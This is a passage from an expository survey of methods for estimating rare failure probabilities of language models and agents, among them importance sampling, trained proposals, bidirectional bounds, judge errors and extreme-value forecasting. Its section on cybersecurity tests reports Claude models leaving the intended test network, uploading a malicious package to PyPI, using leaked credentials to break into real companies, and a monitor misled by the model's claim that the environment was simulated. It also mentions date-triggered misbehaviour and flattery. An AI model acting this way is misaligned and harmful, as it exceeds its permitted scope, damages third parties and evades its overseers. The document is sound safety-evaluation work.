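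| Tokens | Relative variance of the weight | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 500 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 2,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^10 |

An estimate from a thousand samples of 2,000 tokens each would usually be far too low, as with Gaussian work of variance 20.

An agent's run can be much longer. To keep the relative variance at 1.7 over 100,000 tokens, v would have to be 0.00001, so the two models' token probabilities could differ by only about 0.3%. Changes that small, spread evenly over the run, would achieve little, because they could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million kind of failure to at most about 90 in a million.

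The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the weights vary as much among failures as among all responses. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best tilt gave the log weight a variance of 25, but 570 samples were enough because the failures had fairly similar weights. The ideal proposal gives all failures equal weight, however long the run. So a long run does not rule out importance sampling, but the modified agent has to differ from the original mainly where the difference leads to failure.

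One way to do this is to use the modified model for only part of the run. The ratio is exactly 1 for every token the original model writes, so a run of 100,000 tokens with a modified stretch of 100 has the same weight variance as a 100-token response written entirely by the modified model. But the modification makes a failure more common only if something in those 100 tokens can cause it. If an agent fails because of a decision at token 50,000, a modified stretch at token 60,000 won't make that failure more common.

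### Harmful responses from safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues first measured how much testing a single response per query can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. The table compares 10,000 random responses per query with the single response each model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

| Model | Queries with a harmful response, one deterministic response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
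|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of queries rose from 5 to about 230. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it gave harmful responses to fewer queries, but after about 1,000 samples the order reversed.

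To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, the team built a family of modified models with three settings. Increasing the first, the strength of the modification, makes harmful responses more common but also moves the model further from the original. The other two settings limit the importance weights. The mixing share is how much of each token's probability comes from the original model, and the switching point is the number of tokens after which the original model generates the rest of the response.

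With a mixing share of 0.2, the proposal gives every token at least a fifth of its original probability, so it can produce any response the original can, and each token's ratio is at most 5. These ratios multiply, so the limit for a 100-token response is 5^100. Choosing between the two models once per response, instead of mixing them at every token, would limit the weight of the whole response to 5. The proposal would then need at most about five times as many samples as counting, however badly the modified model matched the original.

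The team chose the settings with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the queries. They generated a pilot sample of responses under randomly chosen settings and weighted the harmful ones to represent the original model's failures. They then picked the settings under which those weighted failures were most probable, and used them for every query. Judging by the pilot failures, these settings bring the proposal as close to the ideal one as the family allows. Because the choice depends on these failures, the method needs some before it can start.

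Importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per query generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 10^-4. Results were similar for two other behaviours, flattering the user and inventing facts, each tested on 20 ordinary questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct estimation at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

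The agreement is convincing for probabilities of 10^-3 and above. For a query with ten failures in 10,000 responses, the 95% interval of the direct estimate runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. The comparison becomes unreliable at lower probabilities because the team left out queries with no observed failures. A query with a true probability of 10^-5 would be left out about nine times in ten. Otherwise, its direct estimate would be at least 10^-4, or at least ten times the true value.

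Estimates below 10^-4 have nothing to be checked against. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12. This may be right, but the estimate would also be tiny if the modified model wrote only failures that are very improbable under the original model, because their weights would be tiny. In Liu and colleagues' test on a toxic story with a probability near 10^-5, the same method was less precise than counting.

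All of these experiments used single questions and models that answer without intermediate reasoning. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending the method to conversations and reasoning models. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios from all the model's turns, and a simulated user's probabilities cancel. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. Hidden reasoning can be thousands of tokens long, so the growth of the weights would matter most for these models.

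### Training the proposal

Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains a copy of the model to be a good proposal. The analyst supplies a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, so the method doesn't need examples of the failure. For the event "this token appears in the output", the surrogate is the token's average log probability. The team also used this quantity as the score in its test of transition path sampling.

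The training objective rewards a higher surrogate and penalises the difference between the copy's token probabilities and the original's at every position, averaged over the copy's own outputs. The penalty gets stronger when the effective sample size falls below a target. The algorithm first measures the effective sample size over all outputs, then over only those that contain the event once they make up a tenth of the total. After 300 rounds of 128 outputs each, the algorithm stops training and estimates the probability from fresh samples.

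Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. They compared methods by the number of samples each needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The table compares the method with counting for ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. A gain of 100 means counting needs 100 times as many samples.

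| Event | Probability | Gain in samples | Gain in computing time, training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token (average of ten events) | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 250,000 | 1,750 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 196 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 12 | 0.017 |

Training takes nearly all the computing time. For ten-token outputs, training took 213 seconds, and drawing 128 samples afterwards took less than one second. The method is therefore much slower than counting for common events, as the last row shows, but much faster for very rare ones. For single-token events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the average gain in computing time stayed above 800 at output lengths of 10, 30 and 50 tokens and at every level of accuracy plotted.

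With only 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error, averaged over GPT-2 Small events with probabilities below 10^-7, was 1.17 orders of magnitude. For a typical event, 19 out of 20 estimates were therefore off by a factor of about 15 or less. That is useful for deciding whether a failure is closer to one in a million or one in a billion. Errors were larger on Gemma-2, which the team tested only on ten-token outputs.

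The penalty on token probabilities seems to have kept the importance weights under control up to 50 tokens, but Yang and colleagues say it can't guarantee that training finds every way an event can happen. If training misses some, the effective sample size can stay high while the estimate is far too low. They saw signs of this for a token with a probability near 10^-10, where the estimates scattered widely and mostly fell below the true value. They also took a copy trained to write "connect" and used it for events that other tokens could also satisfy, and the error grew as they added alternatives.

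These events are much simpler than catastrophes. The appearance of a single token in a 50-token output has a surrogate that matches it almost perfectly, and its probability is easy to check. A catastrophe caused by an agent would depend on a long run, could happen by many routes, and would have to be recognised by a fallible judge. The table suggests that the gains could shrink quickly as routes are added. When three words could appear in any of six orders instead of one, the gain in samples fell from 2,090 to 196, although the event became three times as common.

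Yang and colleagues consider an agent that obtains elevated permissions and then deletes data. The agent must issue a delete command to fail this way, so the probability of that command could serve as the surrogate. Many of the resulting samples would be false alarms, in which the agent lacks the permissions. These would count as zero, which wastes samples but does little other harm. A surrogate that leaves out some of the ways to delete data is worse, because the copy may then learn to avoid them. They did not test such an agent, and say that there are not yet any realistic failures with reliable reference probabilities.

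### Reweighting or extrapolating

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies failures that developers have already made rarer by fine-tuning. Its main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret values in constant time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret values. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contains no failures.

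The method uses a family of models indexed by a number α. The fine-tuned model has α = −1, the model it came from has α = 0, and failures become more common as α increases. A small scan without any judging shows how far each model in the family has moved from the one at α = 0. The method uses this scan to pick a value of α at which failures are common but not yet close to certain. All the judged samples come from the model at that α.

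The same batch of samples gives two estimates, the usual sum of importance weights and an extrapolation based on the slope of the log failure probability with respect to α. This slope equals the average rate at which the log probabilities of the failing responses change with α, and software can calculate that rate for each response. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or 12.1%. If the slope were 1.5 from there to α = −1, the log failure probability would fall by 1.5 × 5.5 = 8.25, and the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.121 × e^−8.25, about 3 × 10^-5.

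Unlike reweighting, extrapolation assumes that the slope stays the same along the whole path, which is not guaranteed. Reichherzer and colleagues found reweighting more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes a single form. For longer function bodies, failures take several forms, and the amplified model does not always produce all of them. Reweighting was sometimes wrong by a large factor in these cases, and extrapolation avoided these errors. In 37 of 41 test cases, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method used up to about 1,000 judged responses per estimate and estimated probabilities as low as about 10^-5.

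### Capping the amplification

A 2026 proposal would limit how far the modified model can depart from the original by capping the probability of each possible next token at a fixed multiple of its original probability. Any excess would go to the other tokens. With a cap of 2, a token with an original probability of 0.001 can have at most 0.002.

If the product of the caps over a response is C, the capped model can produce no response, and therefore no kind of failure, with more than C times its original probability. Dividing the capped model's failure rate by C therefore gives a lower bound on the original model's failure probability, without the need for importance weights. If C is 1,000 and the capped model fails in 10% of its responses, the original model fails with probability at least 10^-4, apart from sampling error.

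The same cap on every token would make this bound useless for long texts, since a cap of 2 over 100 tokens allows amplification by 2^100, or about 10^30. Holding C to 1,000 over 2,000 tokens would allow a change of only 0.35% per token. The proposal therefore lets the cap vary between tokens but fixes the total for the whole response. The modified model could multiply the probabilities of three crucial tokens by 10 each and leave the rest unchanged. Once it had used up the total, the original model would write the remainder.

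The cap limits how small a weight can be, but not how large. Large weights come from failures that the modified model makes less common. In the example with failures A and B, a capped model could still rarely produce B. The bound would remain valid, but it would only be a lower bound on the original model's failure rate, and a safety case needs an upper bound.

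## Checking an estimate that counting cannot confirm

A lower bound on a failure probability is much easier to establish than an upper bound. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, explain that a lower bound only requires finding some of the probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there is no more to find. An analyst who finds a failure and computes the probability that the model writes it knows that the total failure probability p is at least that high. But finding more failures, however many, doesn't prove that there are no other kinds.

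### The one-sided guarantee

Importance sampling, annealed importance sampling and weighted ensemble all give estimates that are never negative and that equal the true probability p on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that such an estimate is at least k times p is at most 1/k. If it were higher, those overestimates alone would pull the average above p. For example, if p were 10^-8, at most one experiment in 1,000 would be expected to give an estimate of 10^-5 or more, so an estimate of 10^-5 is strong evidence against a true probability of 10^-8.

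Repeating the experiment strengthens the guarantee. The chance that five independent estimates are all at least 2p is at most 1/32, so half the smallest estimate is a lower bound on p with about 97% confidence.

Nothing comparable limits underestimates. As direct sampling shows, an unbiased estimator can return zero in almost every experiment.

### A missed kind of failure

A variant of the earlier example with two kinds of failure, A and B, shows that an underestimate can look sound. The original model produces A with probability 10^-6 and B with probability 10^-5, so p is 1.1 × 10^-5. The modified model produces A in half of its responses but B in only one response per billion. Among 10,000 of its responses, about 5,000 are A failures. Half of these have an importance weight of 10^-6, and the other half have a weight of 3 × 10^-6.

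The estimate is 10^-6, with an apparent standard error of 1.2% and an effective sample size of 4,000 for the failures. Yet the true probability is 11 times the estimate, and only one experiment in 100,000 would contain a B failure.

Repeating the experiment a few times would give nearly the same wrong answer. For some tokens, Parulekar and Liu's splitting runs gave estimates that were close to each other but far too low.

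A second method may also miss B if A is easier for both methods to find. Grosse and colleagues mention cases where very different algorithms agreed closely on a value that was far from the truth.

Ordinary sampling provides a limited check. In this example, 300,000 responses from the original model would have a 96% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 26% if p were really 10^-6. A sample with no failures gives an upper bound on p even if nobody has thought of B, as long as the judge would recognise B. But the sample has to contain about 3/p responses.

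### Running the process in reverse

In the RNA experiments, the researchers could tell they had too few pulls because the unfolding and refolding estimates disagreed. Guo and colleagues attribute the error in both directions to the system lagging behind the distribution it is meant to follow. Forward runs tend to underestimate a failure probability p, and reverse runs tend to overestimate it.

Grosse and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical method called bidirectional Monte Carlo. They wanted to calculate a model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a statistical model gives to the observed data, averaged over the model's unknown parameters. The marginal likelihood is a normalising constant, Z, and the method estimates it twice:

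1. Forward runs of annealed importance sampling start from the parameters' distribution before seeing the data and end at their distribution given the data. The average weight is Z.
2. Reverse runs start from an exact sample of the parameters given the data and go through the same stages backwards. The average weight is 1/Z.

Markov's inequality applies to both averages. An unbiased estimate of 1/Z exceeds k/Z with probability at most 1/k, so its reciprocal falls below Z/k with probability at most 1/k. This makes the reciprocal a probabilistic upper bound on Z. Adding stages brings the two estimates of Z together. Once they agree to within a factor of about 2.7, both are very unlikely to be wrong by a large factor.

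For an AI failure, the exact sample is a failure drawn with the same relative probability that the original model gives it. The first failure to turn up in direct sampling qualifies. The simplest reverse estimate uses a single step. For an exact failure x, let P(x) be its probability under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the modified one. The average of Q(x)/P(x) over exact failures is

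Σ P(x)/p × Q(x)/P(x) = r/p

where the sum runs over all failures and r is the share of the modified model's responses that fail. The analyst can measure r easily, and dividing by it gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p. The factor r appears because reverse runs start only from failures, never from safe responses. Leaving it out would make the upper bound looser but still valid.

In the example with A and B, ten out of eleven exact failures are of type B. Each of these has Q(x)/P(x) = 10^-4, which gives a reverse estimate of p of 0.5/10^-4 = 5,000. This is useless as a probability, but its disagreement with the forward estimate of 10^-6 shows that something is badly wrong. The remaining one in eleven is of type A and gives a reverse estimate that is also near 10^-6, so it doesn't reveal the problem. With five exact failures, the chance that all are of type A is about one in 160,000.

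A single step often gives a very loose bound, even with exact samples. This is why Grosse and colleagues use many small ones.

### Why exact failures are hard to get

Direct sampling takes 1/p runs on average to produce one exact failure. That is a hundredth of the runs needed to estimate p by counting with a relative error of 10%, but it is still a billion runs when p is 10^-9.

Xun and colleagues generated 50 million responses per prompt, but 32 of their 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour still had fewer than 500 examples. They found no method that produced failures both with little compute and in the right proportions. Methods that only changed the prompt or steered the model's activations stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real failures took about a million runs to match them.

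A failure found by searching is not a reliable starting point for the reverse estimate. In the example, a search that finds only A gives a reverse estimate near 10^-6, which matches the forward estimate, but both are 11 times too low. Grosse and colleagues point out that the upper bound fails in this way when the starting samples come from a sampler that missed an important group.

Grosse and colleagues got their exact samples by simulating data. They drew parameters first and then generated data from them, so the parameters were an exact sample given that data. A tester could build practice problems for a language model in the same way. The model writes a response, and the tester defines the event as ending with the same three tokens as that response. Even if the event has a probability of 10^-9, the tester already has an exact sample of it and can run an estimator in both directions. For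 real data, Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound, and they regarded results on simulated data as only a rough guide.

### Scoring an estimator when the answer is known

Estimators are often compared by their squared relative error, (estimate/p − 1)², where p is the true probability. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, but no underestimate can score more than 1, so a method that always returned zero would score better than one that was always three times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, includes an example of this problem. Its estimates for a token with a probability near 10^-10 were the worst in the comparison and mostly too low, but by this measure the token showed the largest improvement over counting.

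Taking logarithms gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes a method's average error infinite. Wu and Hilton's error measure had the same problem, so they adjusted the estimates before calculating the error.

Parulekar and Liu designed the shifted-power loss to handle zeros without such an adjustment. For an estimate s, it is

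p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to s.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when s is zero. The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same at 10^-5 as at 10^-9. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. These are the losses for tenfold errors when ε is negligible:

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
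|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared relative error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 |

Changing α can reverse the ranking of methods. The next table gives average losses for the two best methods in the token benchmark: GA-AMLS, which runs splitting on activations, and QLD, which recombines parts of recorded activations.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
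|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth, but some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low gives a loss of 992, while one 1,000 times too high gives a loss of only 5.9. QLD tends to overestimate, so its errors are usually penalized less. More than 90% of the GA-AMLS loss on the two-layer model at α = 2 comes from random hexadecimal prompts, where the distribution of activations that GA-AMLS assumes fits badly.

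The penalty for a zero estimate depends on ε. With the value used for α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5. Parulekar and Liu tried values of ε spanning four orders of magnitude, and the two leading methods kept the same ranking over almost the whole range.

The suggested α for audits of catastrophic risks is between 3 and 6. But at α = 3, the loss for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the loss for an estimate of half the true value. A method that gave every failure a probability of 1 would therefore score better than one whose estimates were always slightly less than half the true value. A loss this lopsided can identify dangerous underestimates, but it is a poor guide to which method is informative.

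Yang and colleagues use a different measure, the quantile log error. They repeat an estimate many times, compute how many powers of ten separate each result from the true probability, and take the 95th percentile. A score of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so the score is finite only if at most 5% of the estimates are zero. Counting needs about 3/p runs to meet that condition. One of their events had a probability of 0.00259, and counting needed 1,156 runs to reach a score of 1, almost exactly 3/p.

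The quantile log error leaves out the worst 5% of results and treats overestimates and underestimates the same. In the example with A and B, it would be about 1.04, since nearly every estimate is 11 times too low. An estimator that was always 11 times too high would get the same score.

### Calibration on known events

All these scores require the true probability, so testers have to use events whose probability they can find another way. Yang and colleagues could use the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability that a single token appears. The probabilities of events closer to real failures were harder to determine, as the rarest GPT-2 Small event of each type shows.

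| Event | Reference probability | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One token in a 50-token output | 4.0 × 10^-9 | 0.7% |
| Three tokens in a set order, in ten tokens | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 7% |
| Three tokens in any order, in ten tokens | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 9% |
| Ten tokens that a classifier rates as almost certainly profane | 8.6 × 10^-5 | 15% |

The single-token reference used about a million outputs, and the others used half as many. There is no quick way to compute the probability of profanity from the token probabilities, so its reference came from counting profane outputs.

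A tester can also check an estimator by planting a failure. Suppose the tester trains a copy of a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and includes the phrase in one prompt in ten million. If counting shows that the copy misbehaves on 80% of the prompts with the phrase, the planted failure has a probability of 8 × 10^-8, and an estimator that returns 10^-10 has missed it. Finding the planted failure is a useful test, but natural failures may be harder to find, especially if the tester designed the score function knowing the phrase.

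The check that takes the least compute is to calibrate a method on moderately rare events, which counting can confirm, and then trust it on rarer ones, but its errors can change with rarity. Transition path sampling was accurate for the most common token in its test but gave estimates of zero for the three rarest. QLD's overestimates were larger for the rarest tokens.

The best method can also depend on how rare the token is. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu found that GA-AMLS beat QLD on all three models for tokens with probabilities between about 10^-8 and 5 × 10^-8. For more common tokens, QLD was as good or better on some models. A tester who used the more common tokens to choose between the methods could pick the worse one for the rarer tokens.

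Calibration can rule out a method that gets the probabilities of known events wrong, but a rarer failure may happen in a different way from any of the known ones. If the importance sampler in the earlier example had estimated the probabilities of a hundred known failures similar to A to within 10%, that would be good evidence that A's probability is near 10^-6, but it would not make the sampler any more likely to find B.

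## From an estimated probability to a failure rate in deployment

A failure probability is specific to a particular model, input distribution, judge and environment. If any of these differs between the test and deployment, even a perfect estimate can be far from the failure rate users experience.

### When the inputs change

Suppose a model fails on every prompt of one kind and on no others, and one test prompt in a million is of that kind. The failure probability on the test prompts is 10^-6. If these prompts are 100 times as common in deployment, the failure probability there is 10^-4. With a billion uses a day, the model would fail 100,000 times a day instead of 1,000.

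If no failing input is more than C times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure probability in deployment is at most C times the failure probability in the test. No such bound exists if some deployment inputs have zero probability in the test, because the estimate would be the same whether the model handled those inputs well or failed on all of them.

A dangerous change in the inputs can barely alter their overall distribution. In the example, 9,999 of every 10,000 deployment prompts are still of the ordinary kind, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is only 0.00036. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that, however small the divergence between two input distributions, the scores of their riskiest inputs can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough.

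Hilton gives the example of a model that misbehaves only once it detects that a certain year has arrived. If every test prompt comes from before that year, the estimate is zero. A tester could add some prompts with later dates. If these made up a millionth of the test and the model failed on all of them, the estimate would be only 10^-6, even though the model would fail almost every time once the year came. The tester would also need to look at what the failures had in common.

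Ordinary differences in wording can matter almost as much. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For Llama-3.1-8B, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of 1.3 × 10^-7. The riskiest rewording, which asked for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances, had an estimated probability of 0.28, about two million times as high. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but direct sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful answers quickly.

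People also change their prompts in response to the model, which a test with a fixed input distribution doesn't account for. A user who gets a refusal can try other words and publish the ones that work. Suppose a prompt with a failure probability of 0.28 makes up one in a billion ordinary prompts. It adds 2.8 × 10^-10 to the overall failure probability. If it spreads until it makes up one prompt in 10,000, it adds 2.8 × 10^-5.

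### False alarms and missed failures

A judge's false alarms matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose a model fails with probability 10^-6, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one safe response in 1,000. In a billion responses, the judge flags 1,000 failures and about a million safe responses. The recorded failure rate is about 10^-3, 1,000 times too high, and 99.9% of the recorded failures are false alarms.

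Rare-event methods do not remove this error, because they estimate the probability of a flag. They can even make it harder to notice, since a sampler that favours high scores collects any high-scoring text, including text that the judge wrongly scores highly. Dorman and colleagues' stories full of "ru" are a similar case.

Subtracting the false alarms would require knowing their rate very precisely. An error of 10^-6 in that rate is as large as the failure probability, and reducing the standard error to that level would take about a billion correctly labeled safe responses. Reviewing the flagged responses takes much less work. Reviewers would find about ten real failures among 10,000 flagged responses chosen at random, enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of about 32%. If a sampler produced the responses, reviewers would have to choose each one with probability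 proportional to its weight.

A second judge could do some of the reviewing. If it had the same error rate as the first and their mistakes were independent, only one safe response in a million would be flagged by both, so about half of the responses flagged by both would be real failures. Two judges built from similar language models probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

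Missed failures make the estimate too low. A judge that misses half of all failures at random halves the estimate, which is a small error compared with many in rare-event estimation. A judge that always misses a particular kind of failure can cause a much larger error, because that kind may account for most of the failure probability.

### Environments that nobody can rewind

Splitting restarts runs from saved points. A tester can copy a half-written response or a virtual computer, but can't return a customer to an earlier point in a conversation, reset a website that other people are using, or take back an email that has already been sent. Importance sampling doesn't need restarts, but it runs an agent modified to fail more often, which on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

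The alternative is to simulate the outside world. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents at OpenAI, using about 120,000 sessions from the company's employees. A language model imitated the responses of the programs and online services that the agents called. To measure realism, the team showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. With the basic simulator, the model picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time.

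The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if that model could not tell the runs apart.

This test measures how realistic typical runs look, but a rare failure may begin with an unusual response from a tool. If every failure starts with a certain error message, and the simulator produces that message a tenth as often as the real tool, the estimated failure probability will be about ten times too low. Comparing typical runs probably wouldn't reveal the difference.

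### A route that the test left out

A test environment can also have openings that its designers do not know about. In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models had to break into a machine on a private network and retrieve hidden text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found six where a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic added a seventh that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

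In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

An estimate based on the intended environment would have given this failure a probability of zero, because the intended network contained no real companies. The actual probability is the chance of an open connection multiplied by the chance of an attack if the connection is open. Sampling inside a simulation can estimate the chance of an attack if the connection is open, but the chance of an open connection depends on how people set up computers.

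Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. A rate of 82% would add about 8 × 10^-6 to the failure probability if they arose in one run in 100,000, and about 8 × 10^-3 if they arose in one run in 100.

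Closing the connection reduces the first factor but leaves the second unchanged. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In the original PyPI run, Mythos 5 had taken the date on the systems, 2026, as evidence that they were staged. When researchers replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

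Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

Anthropic's earlier safety tests did not predict any of this. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

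The incidents also show how a judge can miss a particular kind of failure. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcripts, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have made the monitor worse on another incident, which it caught only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

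### Updates and shared failures

An estimate can also go out of date when a company changes the model. Williams and colleagues measured how often successive ChatGPT models produced hateful content in real conversations. The rate per 100,000 responses was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. For the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions.

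Copies of a model share the same weights, so whatever makes one copy fail can make the others fail too. In four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 was given the same exercise and attacked the same real company, whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. These four runs are much weaker evidence about how often models attack real companies than four independent incidents would be.

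Shared failures can also be more harmful. Suppose a million copies of a model each fail with probability 10^-6 a day. If the failures are independent, more than ten copies will fail on about one day in 100 million. If the copies instead all fail in response to a trigger that appears on one day in a million, the average is still one failure a day, but all million copies fail at once. Using one copy to check another does not help with the shared trigger, because the probability that both fail is still 10^-6, rather than the 10^-12 it would be if they failed independently.

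### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Even if none of this changes, a test with a thousand prompts has to represent a deployment with millions. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the test to the deployment with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method starts from the failure probability of each test prompt, which importance sampling can estimate.

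1. Convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a riskier prompt.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores.
3. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign for b.)
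4. Convert the score back into a failure probability, e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.0006, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.011. Then −ln p falls from 7.4 to 4.5, a factor of 1.65, when the prompts become ten times as rare. The method assumes that −ln p falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.066, and one in 100,000 has at least 0.19.

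The forecast is not an upper bound. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the riskiest of n prompts exceeds the true value of Q(n) about 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

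In most of these tests, "failure" meant writing one particular harmful sentence, and software can compute the probability of that sentence without sampling. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these failures were common enough to count in 100 to 500 answers per prompt.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n.

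They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rephrased questions and accurately predicted the risk for the other 70%. This test was easier than deployment would be, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and a random split leaves versions of almost every question in both. The result therefore concerns new wordings of familiar questions. An analyst would still need to assume a shape for the tail to extrapolate to failure probabilities higher than any in the test.

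### Kinds of prompt missing from the test

The straight line in Jones and colleagues' method can only describe the kinds of prompt in the test. In the earlier example, suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to another kind, on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would still be 0.19, although a deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about 20 on which the model fails every time.

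Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into parts. The first comes from fitting the line to a few top scores and usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. The second depends on whether the tail curves away from a straight line. The third arises when a kind of prompt is missing. It lowers the forecast and can outweigh the others.

They also tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with a word from a blocklist. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The method's tendency to overestimate risk, which is the safer error, is therefore not reliable.

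Their remedy is to train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. The training algorithm repeatedly splits a pool of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. It forecasts the highest scores in the deployment set from those in the test set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

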